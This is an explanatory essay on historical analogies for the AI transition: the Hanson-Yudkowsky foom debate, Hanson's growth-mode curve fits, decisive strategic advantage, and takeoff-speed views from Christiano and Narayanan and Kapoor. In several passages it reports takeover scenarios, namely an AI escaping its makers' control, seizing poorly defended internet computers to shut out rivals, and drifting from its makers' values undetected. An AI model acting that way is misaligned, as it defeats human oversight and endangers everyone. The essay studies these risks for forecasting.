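# Historical comparisons for the AI transition: the Industrial Revolution, the atomic bomb monopoly, the agricultural revolution and the rise of humans

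## What is being compared, and why control is at stake

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask whether one actor will be able to dominate all the others once machines can do most human work. The actor could be a government, a company, an alliance that holds together, or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. No earlier event closely matches the transition to such machines, so they reason from older upheavals, mostly from four of them.

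- The Industrial Revolution started in Britain and made Britain rich and powerful, but the rest of Western Europe caught up. Anyone who takes it as the guide will expect the leaders to gain a great deal and none of them to end up in sole control.
- The agricultural revolution began roughly ten thousand years ago. Farmers moved onto the land of hunter-gatherers, and hunter-gatherers also took up farming themselves, which suggests a bigger prize for early starters than industry gave, though still one that imitators could share.
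- The rise of humans looks far more lopsided. One line of apes acquired language and a culture that accumulates, its nearest relatives could borrow neither, and a single species now dominates the planet.
- The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Here the apparent lesson is that one actor can hold an overwhelming lead for a few years and then lose it without having conquered the world.

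The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to shape this discussion. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), they argue at length over the comparisons with industry, farming and the rise of humans. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, bluntly likens the first state to own a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to the first state to own nuclear weapons.

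### Forecasting from similar cases

Suppose a family wants to know how long an extension to its house will take. It could list the jobs (foundations, walls, roof, wiring), estimate the weeks each will need, and add them up. This is the inside view, a forecast made by reasoning about the causes at work in the particular case. Or the family could ask how long the last twenty extensions in the neighborhood took. This is the outside view, a forecast made from the record of similar past cases without modelling the new case in detail. The twenty extensions are the reference class, the past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. If most of the neighbors needed nine months and the family estimates four, the neighbors' record is probably the better guide, because it already includes delays from late deliveries and bad weather, which people tend to leave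 out of their plans.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) set out the two views. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and so neglect the statistics of the past when they judge their own plans. One of their examples, reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a mistake Kahneman made himself. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how many months they still needed to complete a draft. The guesses, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert answered that about 40 percent had eventually given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also couldn't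 think of any way in which Kahneman's team was better than the others. The team quietly dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

One case proves little, and Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of that forecast was a fluke. He defended the method on general grounds, saying that the outside view gives a forecaster a ballpark estimate "if the reference class is properly chosen". Builders and engineers can usually meet that condition because they have many finished projects to look back on. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use reference classes in addition to their traditional methods.

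There are no completed AI transitions to study. When Hanson applied the outside view to AI in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, he counted perhaps four comparable events in the history of animal life: the arrival of brains, humans, farming and industry. Each began what he calls a faster growth mode. With so few cases, the answer depends heavily on which ones are included. Another Astral Codex Ten essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, uses the old label "reference class tennis" for debates in which each side keeps offering the analogy it prefers. Yudkowsky would rather reason about how AI itself works, though he often returns to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

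### Advantage, takeoff and foom

The usual definition of "dominate" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2014 he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let an actor achieve complete world domination.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from Bostrom's definition and describes a way to get there without military force, the obvious means. If AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger, a country that begins with more than half of world output could pull away from the others until it produced over 99 percent, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could do this, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. On this account, whether one country gains control depends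 partly on what the leading country decides to do.

Bostrom's definition covers what an actor could do, whether or not the actor does it. The standard example is the American bomb monopoly, when the United States may have been able to keep every rival from building a bomb by threatening or carrying out a first strike, but did not try. Bostrom gives several reasons why people in such a position might hold back. Drastic action could kill enormous numbers of people, nobody can be sure how it will end, and members of the winning group have to fear that some of them will later turn on the rest. He thinks these reasons might apply much less to an AI, which could be a single agent with no factions and could have far less doubt about the outcome. Yudkowsky also separates power from its use. In a 2008 comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could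 still be "quite Friendly" if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do.

How big a lead anyone gets may depend on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers define fast and slow takeoffs differently. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and his slow one lasts decades or centuries, with months or years in between. In a later debate, summarized in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could take less than a decade, which is far too short to be slow by Bostrom's definition.

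Foom is a takeoff in which one AI system or project improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. The term implies that progress is both fast and concentrated in one place, though all the world's machines might instead improve quickly together. Yudkowsky describes foom with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to other researchers' published work. Its program becomes able to rewrite itself, and each version then builds a better one.

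### Why the answer matters for action

If one actor is going to hold a decisive strategic advantage, it matters most who that is and what they do with it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how the speed of takeoff affects what AI safety researchers should do now. In a very fast takeoff, or "foom", they must have every method ready beforehand because there is no chance for trial and error. Whichever team owns the first such AI has complete control over the process, so a careful team could do everything right without lobbying any government. In a gradual takeoff, there is time to test weaker systems, but nobody is in charge. States and firms compete politically and economically, and the outcome depends on the rules they accept, the bargains they make and the institutions that enforce both. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff should therefore spend less effort on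 getting each technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to steer public and corporate policy.

The advice can diverge widely, as it does on openness. Hanson wrote in November 2008 that anyone who fears a single dominant competitor should promote whatever narrows the gap between the best and the rest, such as leaks of information, shared standards and antitrust action. Yudkowsky, who thought a single winner likely, said in 2011 that he would prefer more secrecy because it favors concentrated projects, which made him "feel slightly better about the outcome".

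Beliefs about whether AI will produce a single winner can do harm before anyone has an advantage to use. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses nuclear weapons as an example. A state that learns its rival will have the bomb next year can surrender or try "some desperate gambit" to destroy the program, and a state that already has the bomb is under pressure to use its lead before the lead expires. By the essay's reasoning, superintelligence would create the same incentives if governments thought it decisive. A false forecast of a single winner could therefore start an unnecessary conflict. If governments wrongly expected no single winner, they would be negotiating rules for a competition that one project was about to win.

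### The debate of 2008 and after

Hanson and Yudkowsky had their original exchange on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time. Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University, dates it from June to December 2008, and most of the posts are from November and December. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts.

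Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion (smart machines designing still smarter ones) would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Before the debate, 45 listeners supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterward, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, with many more undecided. Hanson claimed the win but discounted it, saying that contrarians usually win such debates.

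The motion is about first-mover gain, which is how much those who start a transition gain relative to everyone else, and its threshold is the gain that farming and industry gave. A listener could vote for it and still expect nobody to come near world domination.

MIRI published the posts as a book in 2013, with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky on takeoff dynamics.

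In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. This contradicts later retellings, which often cast his dispute with Yudkowsky as slow against fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for example, presents Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries. He did think it unlikely that one AI in a basement would outcompete the rest of the world, and his main evidence was how little first movers had gained in the most recent past transition. But at Jane Street he granted that Yudkowsky's scenario had some chance of coming true, and said he was glad that somebody was working on it.

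## Growth modes: Hanson's case against a single winner

Hanson estimates that once machines can do most human work, the world economy will grow far faster than it ever has on record. He then argues that no small group will end up with most of the gains. The two claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson made the argument about speed most fully in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He starts by observing that a tractor has thousands of parts, so a much better version of one part improves the tractor only a little. Most such improvements come from people who build and use things rather than from research labs. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve very smoothly. It did so between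 1950 and 2003, when Hanson could find no technology that had much effect on the growth of world output.

Over longer periods, Hanson sees a few abrupt changes of pace separating growth modes, long eras in which the human economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. For the hunting and gathering era, he measures growth by population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans 2 million years ago to about 4 million humans 10,000 years ago. That 400-fold increase is a little under nine doublings, an average of one about every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to a quarter of a million. The same calculation gives much shorter intervals for the later eras.

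| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

If the next jump resembles these two, growth will speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson bases his forecast of a doubling every week to every month on this range, but the printed numbers don't quite match. Dividing a doubling time of fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months.

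The gap probably comes from a different estimate of the industrial doubling time. In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (reproduced in Finney (2004), *Robin Hanson*, a post to a futurist mailing list), Hanson wrote that the change from farming to industry was not over and that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Six years divided by 250 is nine days, and six years divided by 60 is 37 days, which is close to the published range. But a six-year doubling time also makes the jump from farming to industry about 150-fold, not 60-fold. Hanson used the larger jump in 2004 and forecast a doubling every 7 to 16 days. The 2008 range therefore seems to combine the six-year doubling time with the 60-fold jump, which was calculated from a fifteen-year doubling time. A consistent calculation gives three weeks to three months with the fifteen-year figure,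 or one to two weeks with the six-year figure.

The change would also come quickly. In the 2004 essay, Hanson imagined a transition as gradual as the shift to industry, starting from world economic growth of 6 percent in 2040. Growth would reach 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

Hanson is less definite about when this might start. Hunting lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, so after ten doublings of industry a new mode already looks overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as an earlier era of animal brain growth did, the next transition should come by about 2075. The magazine's version also makes him sound more confident than he was. Hanson complained on his blog that the published opening has him expecting an upheaval "more dramatic" than farming and industry, when his last draft had said only that one "may" follow and might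 be just as dramatic.

### Two ways of fitting the curve

The six-year figure comes from Hanson's 1998 working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He took 54 estimates of world output, most of them by the economic historian Brad DeLong, and looked for a small number of exponential curves that would together reproduce them.

Hanson's simplest model adds up one growth curve for each mode, as if each were a separate economy growing at its own constant rate. A faster-growing mode starts tiny and eventually overtakes the slower one. Hanson needed four curves to match the data, one of which doubles every 58 years and corresponds to no obvious era. It seems to be included only because the shift from farming to industry was slower than the other three curves alone would produce.

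He therefore tried a formula that lets a transition be sharp or gradual, known to economists as constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a describes how they interact. When a is 1, the formula is a sum. When a is very large, total output equals the larger of the two, so the economy switches at once. When a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. Hanson's best fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters were competing for the same land and labor. For the arrival of industry it gave a = 0.094, which means a very gradual change in which each sector helped the other.

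| | Sum of four curves | CES with three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time of industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, forecast from data up to 1900 (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |
| Next doubling time | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

The two models fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Hanson preferred the CES version and called its forecast remarkably precise, but that precision comes from the choice of formula. In the plain sum, the odd 58-year curve counts as a separate mode, which adds two small jumps to the record and stretches the forecast to four years. The plain sum also did much better in the one test Hanson ran, on twentieth-century growth.

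His forecasts changed accordingly. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a new doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000, he thought a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks was likely within a century. In the abstract of the paper's final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a growth mode.

### Why machine labor could do it

A pattern in old data is easier to believe if something could cause it to continue. In the 2008 article, Hanson looked for an innovation that could speed up the whole economy, and ruled out most candidates because they affect too small a part of it. Manufacturing made up less than 10 percent of US output, so even a radical improvement there would not be enough. Wages, however, made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.

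Hanson pictures the tasks in an economy as a landscape and machines as a rising sea, with the tasks people do best on the high ground. As the water rises, machines take over the tasks it floods, and the work left to people becomes more valuable. So far the second effect has been stronger, so machines have mostly raised wages. But if many human jobs lie on one wide plateau, a small further rise floods them all at about the same time.

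Hanson expected a plateau because he thought the first machines with human-level ability would be whole brain emulations, computer models copied from scanned human brains. A copied brain would be roughly as good as a person at nearly everything. Growth would then speed up because factories can make machines much faster than families and schools can produce workers, the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, and computers would improve faster with heavier use.

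On Hanson's account, large numbers of machines that merely match people would be enough for an economy that doubles in weeks, even if no AI improved its own mind.

Finney, who passed the 2004 essay on, wondered how it fitted with another of Hanson's papers. In that paper, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, so one invention was unlikely to bring very high growth quickly. The essay gives a partial answer, which is that people have so far remained essential alongside every machine, and the human population grows slowly. Machines that could do almost all tasks would remove that limit, but how quickly depends on whether the plateau exists.

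### Why first movers would gain less

Knowing that growth will be fast isn't enough to predict who will benefit from it. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson therefore looked at the winners of earlier transitions. He thinks those who started each new growth mode gained an advantage, but a smaller one each time, and he offers three explanations.

One explanation is that the winners' descendants have had fewer and fewer generations in which to outbreed everybody else. This follows if first movers stay ahead for a fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations. With 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 10,000 generations in the hunting era, 36 under farming, and less than one under industry. Hanson concedes that this explanation is sensitive to the length of a generation, which matters greatly for AI. If a generation is the time it takes to copy a program,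 thousands could fit into a week. The explanation also assumes that a head start shrinks in step with the doubling time, which he does not defend in the post.

Hanson puts more weight on the sharing of information. A useful mutation spreads only through the descendants of the animal that has it, so it becomes common only if they displace their rivals. People, however, can learn from each other. When a hunter takes up farming or a manufacturer copies a competitor's machine, the insight spreads without its discoverers replacing anyone.

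Interdependence should also make a single winner less likely. A group can easily displace another that it has no dealings with, but trading partners tend to rise together. Hanson's example is Britain, which he thinks gained little from industry relative to the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe gained more relative to everyone outside it. As trade connects more of the world, a small group should find it harder to pull ahead of the rest.

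From this Hanson expected "only a moderate amount of inequality" in the next transition, meaning that one group was unlikely to wipe out the others. In the discussion under the post on Overcoming Bias, he agreed that wealth per person was more unequal across the world than ever before, mainly because the richest had become much richer while the poorest stayed at the lowest feasible level. His forecast therefore leaves room for AI owners to become enormously rich.

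### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In the November 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build a better one, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

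His real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build this kind of rapidly improving tool set. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the century's most powerful invention earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving those tools.

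Hanson doubts that a few missing insights were to blame. He thinks that traveling forward in time and seeing a modern computer would have made little difference to Engelbart. Good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as big ideas, and the small improvements usually build up in a large community of makers and users. He could not recall any small team that had suddenly become powerful by improving its own tools, and asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

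Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He asked what distinguished Engelbart from the "two previous occasions" on which something had taken over the world, neither of which was farming or industry. His answer was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input for its next improvement. Engelbart's case is good evidence that early insight and better tools are not enough to take over the world, but it is weaker evidence about a program that rewrites itself, because the minds doing the improving in Engelbart's laboratory stayed the same.

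### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson then listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. He had ordinary products such as lawnmowers and cell phones in mind, but meant the list to apply to AI projects too. The main conditions follow.

| Tends to widen the gap | Tends to narrow it |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with very unequal resources | Firms need inputs from each other, so suppliers share in a win |
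| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Information leaks, so others copy the leader |
| Somebody can seize a valuable resource cheaply and defend it | Shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Quality depends on many small choices |
| Competitors work for a long time before anyone compares results | Each competitor can settle in a different niche |
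| Laws stop competitors from sharing | Antitrust rules limit how much a few can win |

Yudkowsky accepted every item and added recursivity, large differences in design between competitors, and the possibility of one AI taking over poorly defended computers on the internet and then keeping other AIs out. He also thought competitors would share less if they had different values and each hoped to be the first to reach "the Holy Grail".

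Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on which factors matter but disagreed about how AI would score on them. Hanson attributed the modest gains from farming and industry mainly to information leaking much more easily, and thought this was a good sign. Yudkowsky expected cumulative advantage and recursivity to outweigh everything else. People can observe most of the factors on the list in a particular industry at a particular time, so the list is a more useful guide to AI than the trend across three eras.

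Hanson gave a chance of less than 1 percent that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Both estimates exclude a brain emulation, which Hanson thought likely to come first, and a government or company that gains control over several years.

Hanson's 1 percent estimate for a sudden takeover cannot come from the growth record alone. In reply to a question from Yudkowsky, he put the chance that the series of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. To be consistent, he must also think a sudden takeover is less than 2 to 4 percent likely even if the series fails to continue. That confidence has to rest on his general view that innovation consists of many small improvements that accumulate.

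### How good is the growth record?

The forecast of speed rests on two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third by including animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Human numbers then grew about 150 times faster than that. But brain size and economic output are different things, and he acknowledges that the comparison is loose. (Whether any of these events belong in the same class as AI is a separate dispute.)

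The ancient figures are also weak. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson's series relies on two population estimates: 10,000 people at about 2 million BC, and half a million sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BC. The genetic studies behind them could not rule out steady exponential growth, but they did not show that it happened. Even for later periods, the output figures come mostly from population, because historians assume that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. On Overcoming Bias, a reader was puzzled that growth looked flat from 500 to 300 BC, a period many regard as one of the most creative in history, and someone replied that this view was rather Eurocentric.

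With data like these, other curves fit too. In 2020 David Roodman tried one for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. In exponential growth the percentage rate stays fixed. Roodman let it rise with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is superexponential, so each doubling tends to come sooner than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, added random shocks, and simulated thousands of possible histories. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes the result as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable and could end in explosion or collapse, though he does not believe output will become infinite.

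On Roodman's chart, the farming and industrial revolutions almost disappear into one long acceleration, but his own checks suggest that growth was less smooth. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of his simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, and four readings since 1990 were low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, as Hanson claims. Hanson had himself fitted a curve of this type to 2 million years of data. Its average error was 10 percent, and it reached infinite output in 2004.

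The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts both steady acceleration and Hanson's three exponentials. He thinks the evidence is too poor to show whether growth was speeding up in the years leading up to the Industrial Revolution. He calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to steady acceleration, but thinks it more likely that growth within each earlier era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. Changes in climate and human biology may explain most of the rise and fall in population before farming.

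Recent growth has been slower than Hanson's preferred fit predicts. In that fit, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the CES formula makes total growth the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 percent a year. World output would then be doubling about every twelve and a half years, and the doubling time would still be falling. By Roodman's figures, the most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The economy shows no sign of approaching a six-year doubling time, and without that figure the forecast of one to two weeks has no basis. The forecast of three weeks to three months does not depend on it, but holds only if one trusts the pattern.

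The choice of curve may matter less for a forecast of fast growth in general. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* compares Hanson's modes with Roodman's acceleration and finds that both imply a dramatic speed-up this century, although it finds no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Another argument for fast growth is theoretical and doesn't depend on estimates of prehistoric populations. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very well for workers, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. This argument is close to Hanson's own account of machine labor and supports that account better than two jumps in a rough data series do.

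The claim about winners has no comparable support. It also relies on a handful of transitions, and it depends more on Hanson's version of history. If growth had instead accelerated smoothly, there would be no separate transitions and so no sets of first movers to compare.

### The objection from secrecy

Readers of the June 2008 post challenged the strongest part of its claim about winners. One noted that farming and industry are hard to keep secret because outsiders can usually work out how a product or method functions, whereas the owner of an AI can keep the code on a server and sell only its answers. Even robots could carry tamper-proof hardware. If that is right, information about AI may leak less than information about factories did, and the trend Hanson relies on would reverse. Another reader added that neither the argument from sharing nor the argument from interdependence applies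 to an AI in a basement that needs nobody's knowledge or help.

A third commenter worried that a country might need a generation to overcome its fear of a new technology and adopt it. That delay hardly mattered for farming, but it could leave a country too far behind to catch up if AI advances faster than politics.

Hanson replied that one critic was repeating the standard complaint against outside views, that they neglect crucial information. This is a fair answer to people who simply insist that AI is special, but a poor one to the point about secrecy, which concerns the cause Hanson himself gives for shrinking gains. If gains shrank because ideas became easier to copy, we can infer little from the trend about a technology whose owners can prevent copying. Whether they can depends on security, on staff changing jobs, and on how much a rival can learn from published work.

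### No new mode yet

Growth in 2026 shows no sign of a new mode. On the path Hanson sketched in 2004, growth is 8 percent in the first noticeable year and 14 percent in the next. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its earlier average of 1.4 percent, but it is unclear how much of that rise AI caused. Even at 2.7 percent a year, productivity would take 26 years to double.

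In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains why very capable machines might change little at first. Production is like a chain whose weak links are the tasks people still do by hand. Computers can do certain calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones to do. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's favorite illustration, that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed at about 2 percent.

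In the journal version of the paper, Jones allows that growth in US income per person could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. At 5 percent, income doubles every 14 years, which in Hanson's terms is still the industrial mode. Others expect much more. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports the economist Anton Korinek's warning that fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. (Korinek leads research at the AI company Anthropic. Jones took leave from Stanford to work there in June 2026, after finishing the paper.)

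Jones and Hanson differ mainly over whether machines will reach human level at nearly all tasks at about the same time. Growth jumps if they do, but if they become superb at some tasks while remaining poor at others, those weak links hold growth back for years. Hanson expects machines to reach human level at nearly everything together because brain emulations would, but this reason does not apply to the AI of 2026, which did not come from copying brains.

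Hanson does not expect the jump soon. In a 2024 podcast debate he said that he watches the share of jobs machines can do more cheaply than people, and that it would not be at all crazy for humans to still be better at some jobs in 2100. He expects a new mode to build up over something like five years and to show in figures that economists already track. He also expects growth to be spread across the world, because small parts of the world have rarely grown much faster than the whole for long.

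He also gave a new argument for his low odds of catastrophe, which he said would require seven things to happen. For example, a weak system would have to improve by many orders of magnitude, its makers would have to fail to notice and stop it, its values would have to drift from theirs, and it would have to face no opposition from other AIs. If each of the seven had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all of them happening would be less than 1 percent. His opponent replied that they are not independent, since an AI that had improved that much would also be much harder to monitor and stop.

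## The Industrial Revolution as the guide

Hanson treats industry as the latest entry in a series, but other forecasters take the Industrial Revolution alone as the closest match for AI. They expect many interdependent inventions, supplied by many firms and several countries, with no single moment when one firm or country wins. People who otherwise disagree sharply about AI share this comparison, including some who think AI will remake the economy within a few years and others who think it will need decades.

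### Many inventions and no winner

Accounts of the Industrial Revolution usually begin in Britain in the 1760s, with machines for spinning cotton. James Watt patented a much better steam engine in 1769, but his full-sized engines leaked steam until the mid-1770s, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson found a way to bore cylinders accurately. Engines then pumped water out of coal mines, the coal fueled ironworks, and the iron went into more engines and later into rails. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* shortens the sequence to gears, then the steam engine, then the railroad, each a starting point for the next inventors.

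Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton held their patent until 1800 and grew rich from it, but they never came close to controlling British industry, most of which still ran on water power. They depended on Wilkinson for cylinders and on mine owners for sales, and some mine owners used copied engines and refused to pay. On this view, the owner of the best AI model will hold one valuable part of a system, while others control the chips, electricity, data and access to customers.

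In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes an argument he had often heard. The argument is that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Progress will therefore be continuous, and competitors will pick up each other's advances through trade and theft. The leader will always face rivals who are only slightly weaker and can form a coalition against it.

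The argument depends most on its last step. A coalition can hold back a leader who is a little ahead, but steady progress alone does not guarantee that the lead will be small.

A more general version of the argument is that people have exaggerated the effects of new technologies before. According to an IMF essay (2025), railroads and steam in the nineteenth century, and computers in the late twentieth, raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, and history should make people wary of extreme predictions. This is a fair warning about dates and details. But steam eventually changed nearly everything, so an extreme prediction about it in 1800 could have been right.

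### Christiano: the same shape in a few years

Kokotajlo reports hearing Paul Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760 to 1840, so a transition that much faster would take between about ten months and eight years, which is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's takeoff.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people) before anyone builds AGI itself, because it is easier to do something slightly badly than to do it well. The slightly worse version would already transform the world. It would make the economy grow almost as fast as AGI would and give its owners almost as much military power. Whoever then builds AGI will face competitors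 who already have machines nearly as good.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the essay together in 2021, they started with a passage headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In a slow takeoff, weaker systems are already speeding up the economy in the years before superintelligence, whereas in a fast one those years look ordinary. The two men therefore disagree mainly about what the world will be like before superintelligence, and much less about what will happen once it exists.

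Christiano's premise holds for many technologies but not for all. A slightly worse steam engine still works but burns more coal, whereas a bridge that stops a yard short of the far bank is useless. AI could be partly like the bridge because of Jones's weak links, the tasks people must still do by hand. If a system can do 95 percent of a researcher's job, the remaining 5 percent may delay everything else, and the first system that can do the whole job could be worth far more than its nearest competitor.

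The argument also supports continuous progress better than it supports progress spread across many actors. Christiano describes a slow takeoff as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy "or a large firm", so progress could be smooth inside one firm while everyone else falls behind. Kokotajlo accepts the slogan but still gives a single project at least a 30 percent chance of being able to take over the world. In a later exchange, Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance to a takeoff that is fast by his own definition, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent to something closer to what Yudkowsky imagines.

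### Narayanan and Kapoor: decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be a major one. They argue that a technology changes the world when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it.

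*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages, and Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate them with programming. Researchers develop a method (the large language model), companies turn it into a product (a code editor with AI built in), individuals start to use it (they write simple apps for themselves), and eventually organizations and habits change around it (software becomes extremely personal). Better models speed up the early stages but do much less for the last one, which may need new laws or a different way of organizing a business.

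Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept everything else as it was, and gained little. The big gains came after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which took decades.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

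Figures like these go out of date quickly, and one of them partly undermines the argument. The guide also reports that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically. The obstacle in that case was an awkward menu, which one product update removed.

The argument about institutions is stronger. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In law, competition is so intense that when AI makes both sides more productive, they may fight harder. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the AI system, so a laboratory can't remove them by designing a better one. A company with the best model would still have to wait for hospitals, courts and customers to change.

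It is less clear that this would restrain a government. An intelligence agency can use a new capability against a rival's computers without waiting for hospitals to reorganize, although armies have slow purchasing departments. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though they don't expect self-improvement to overcome the outside limits. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

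### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

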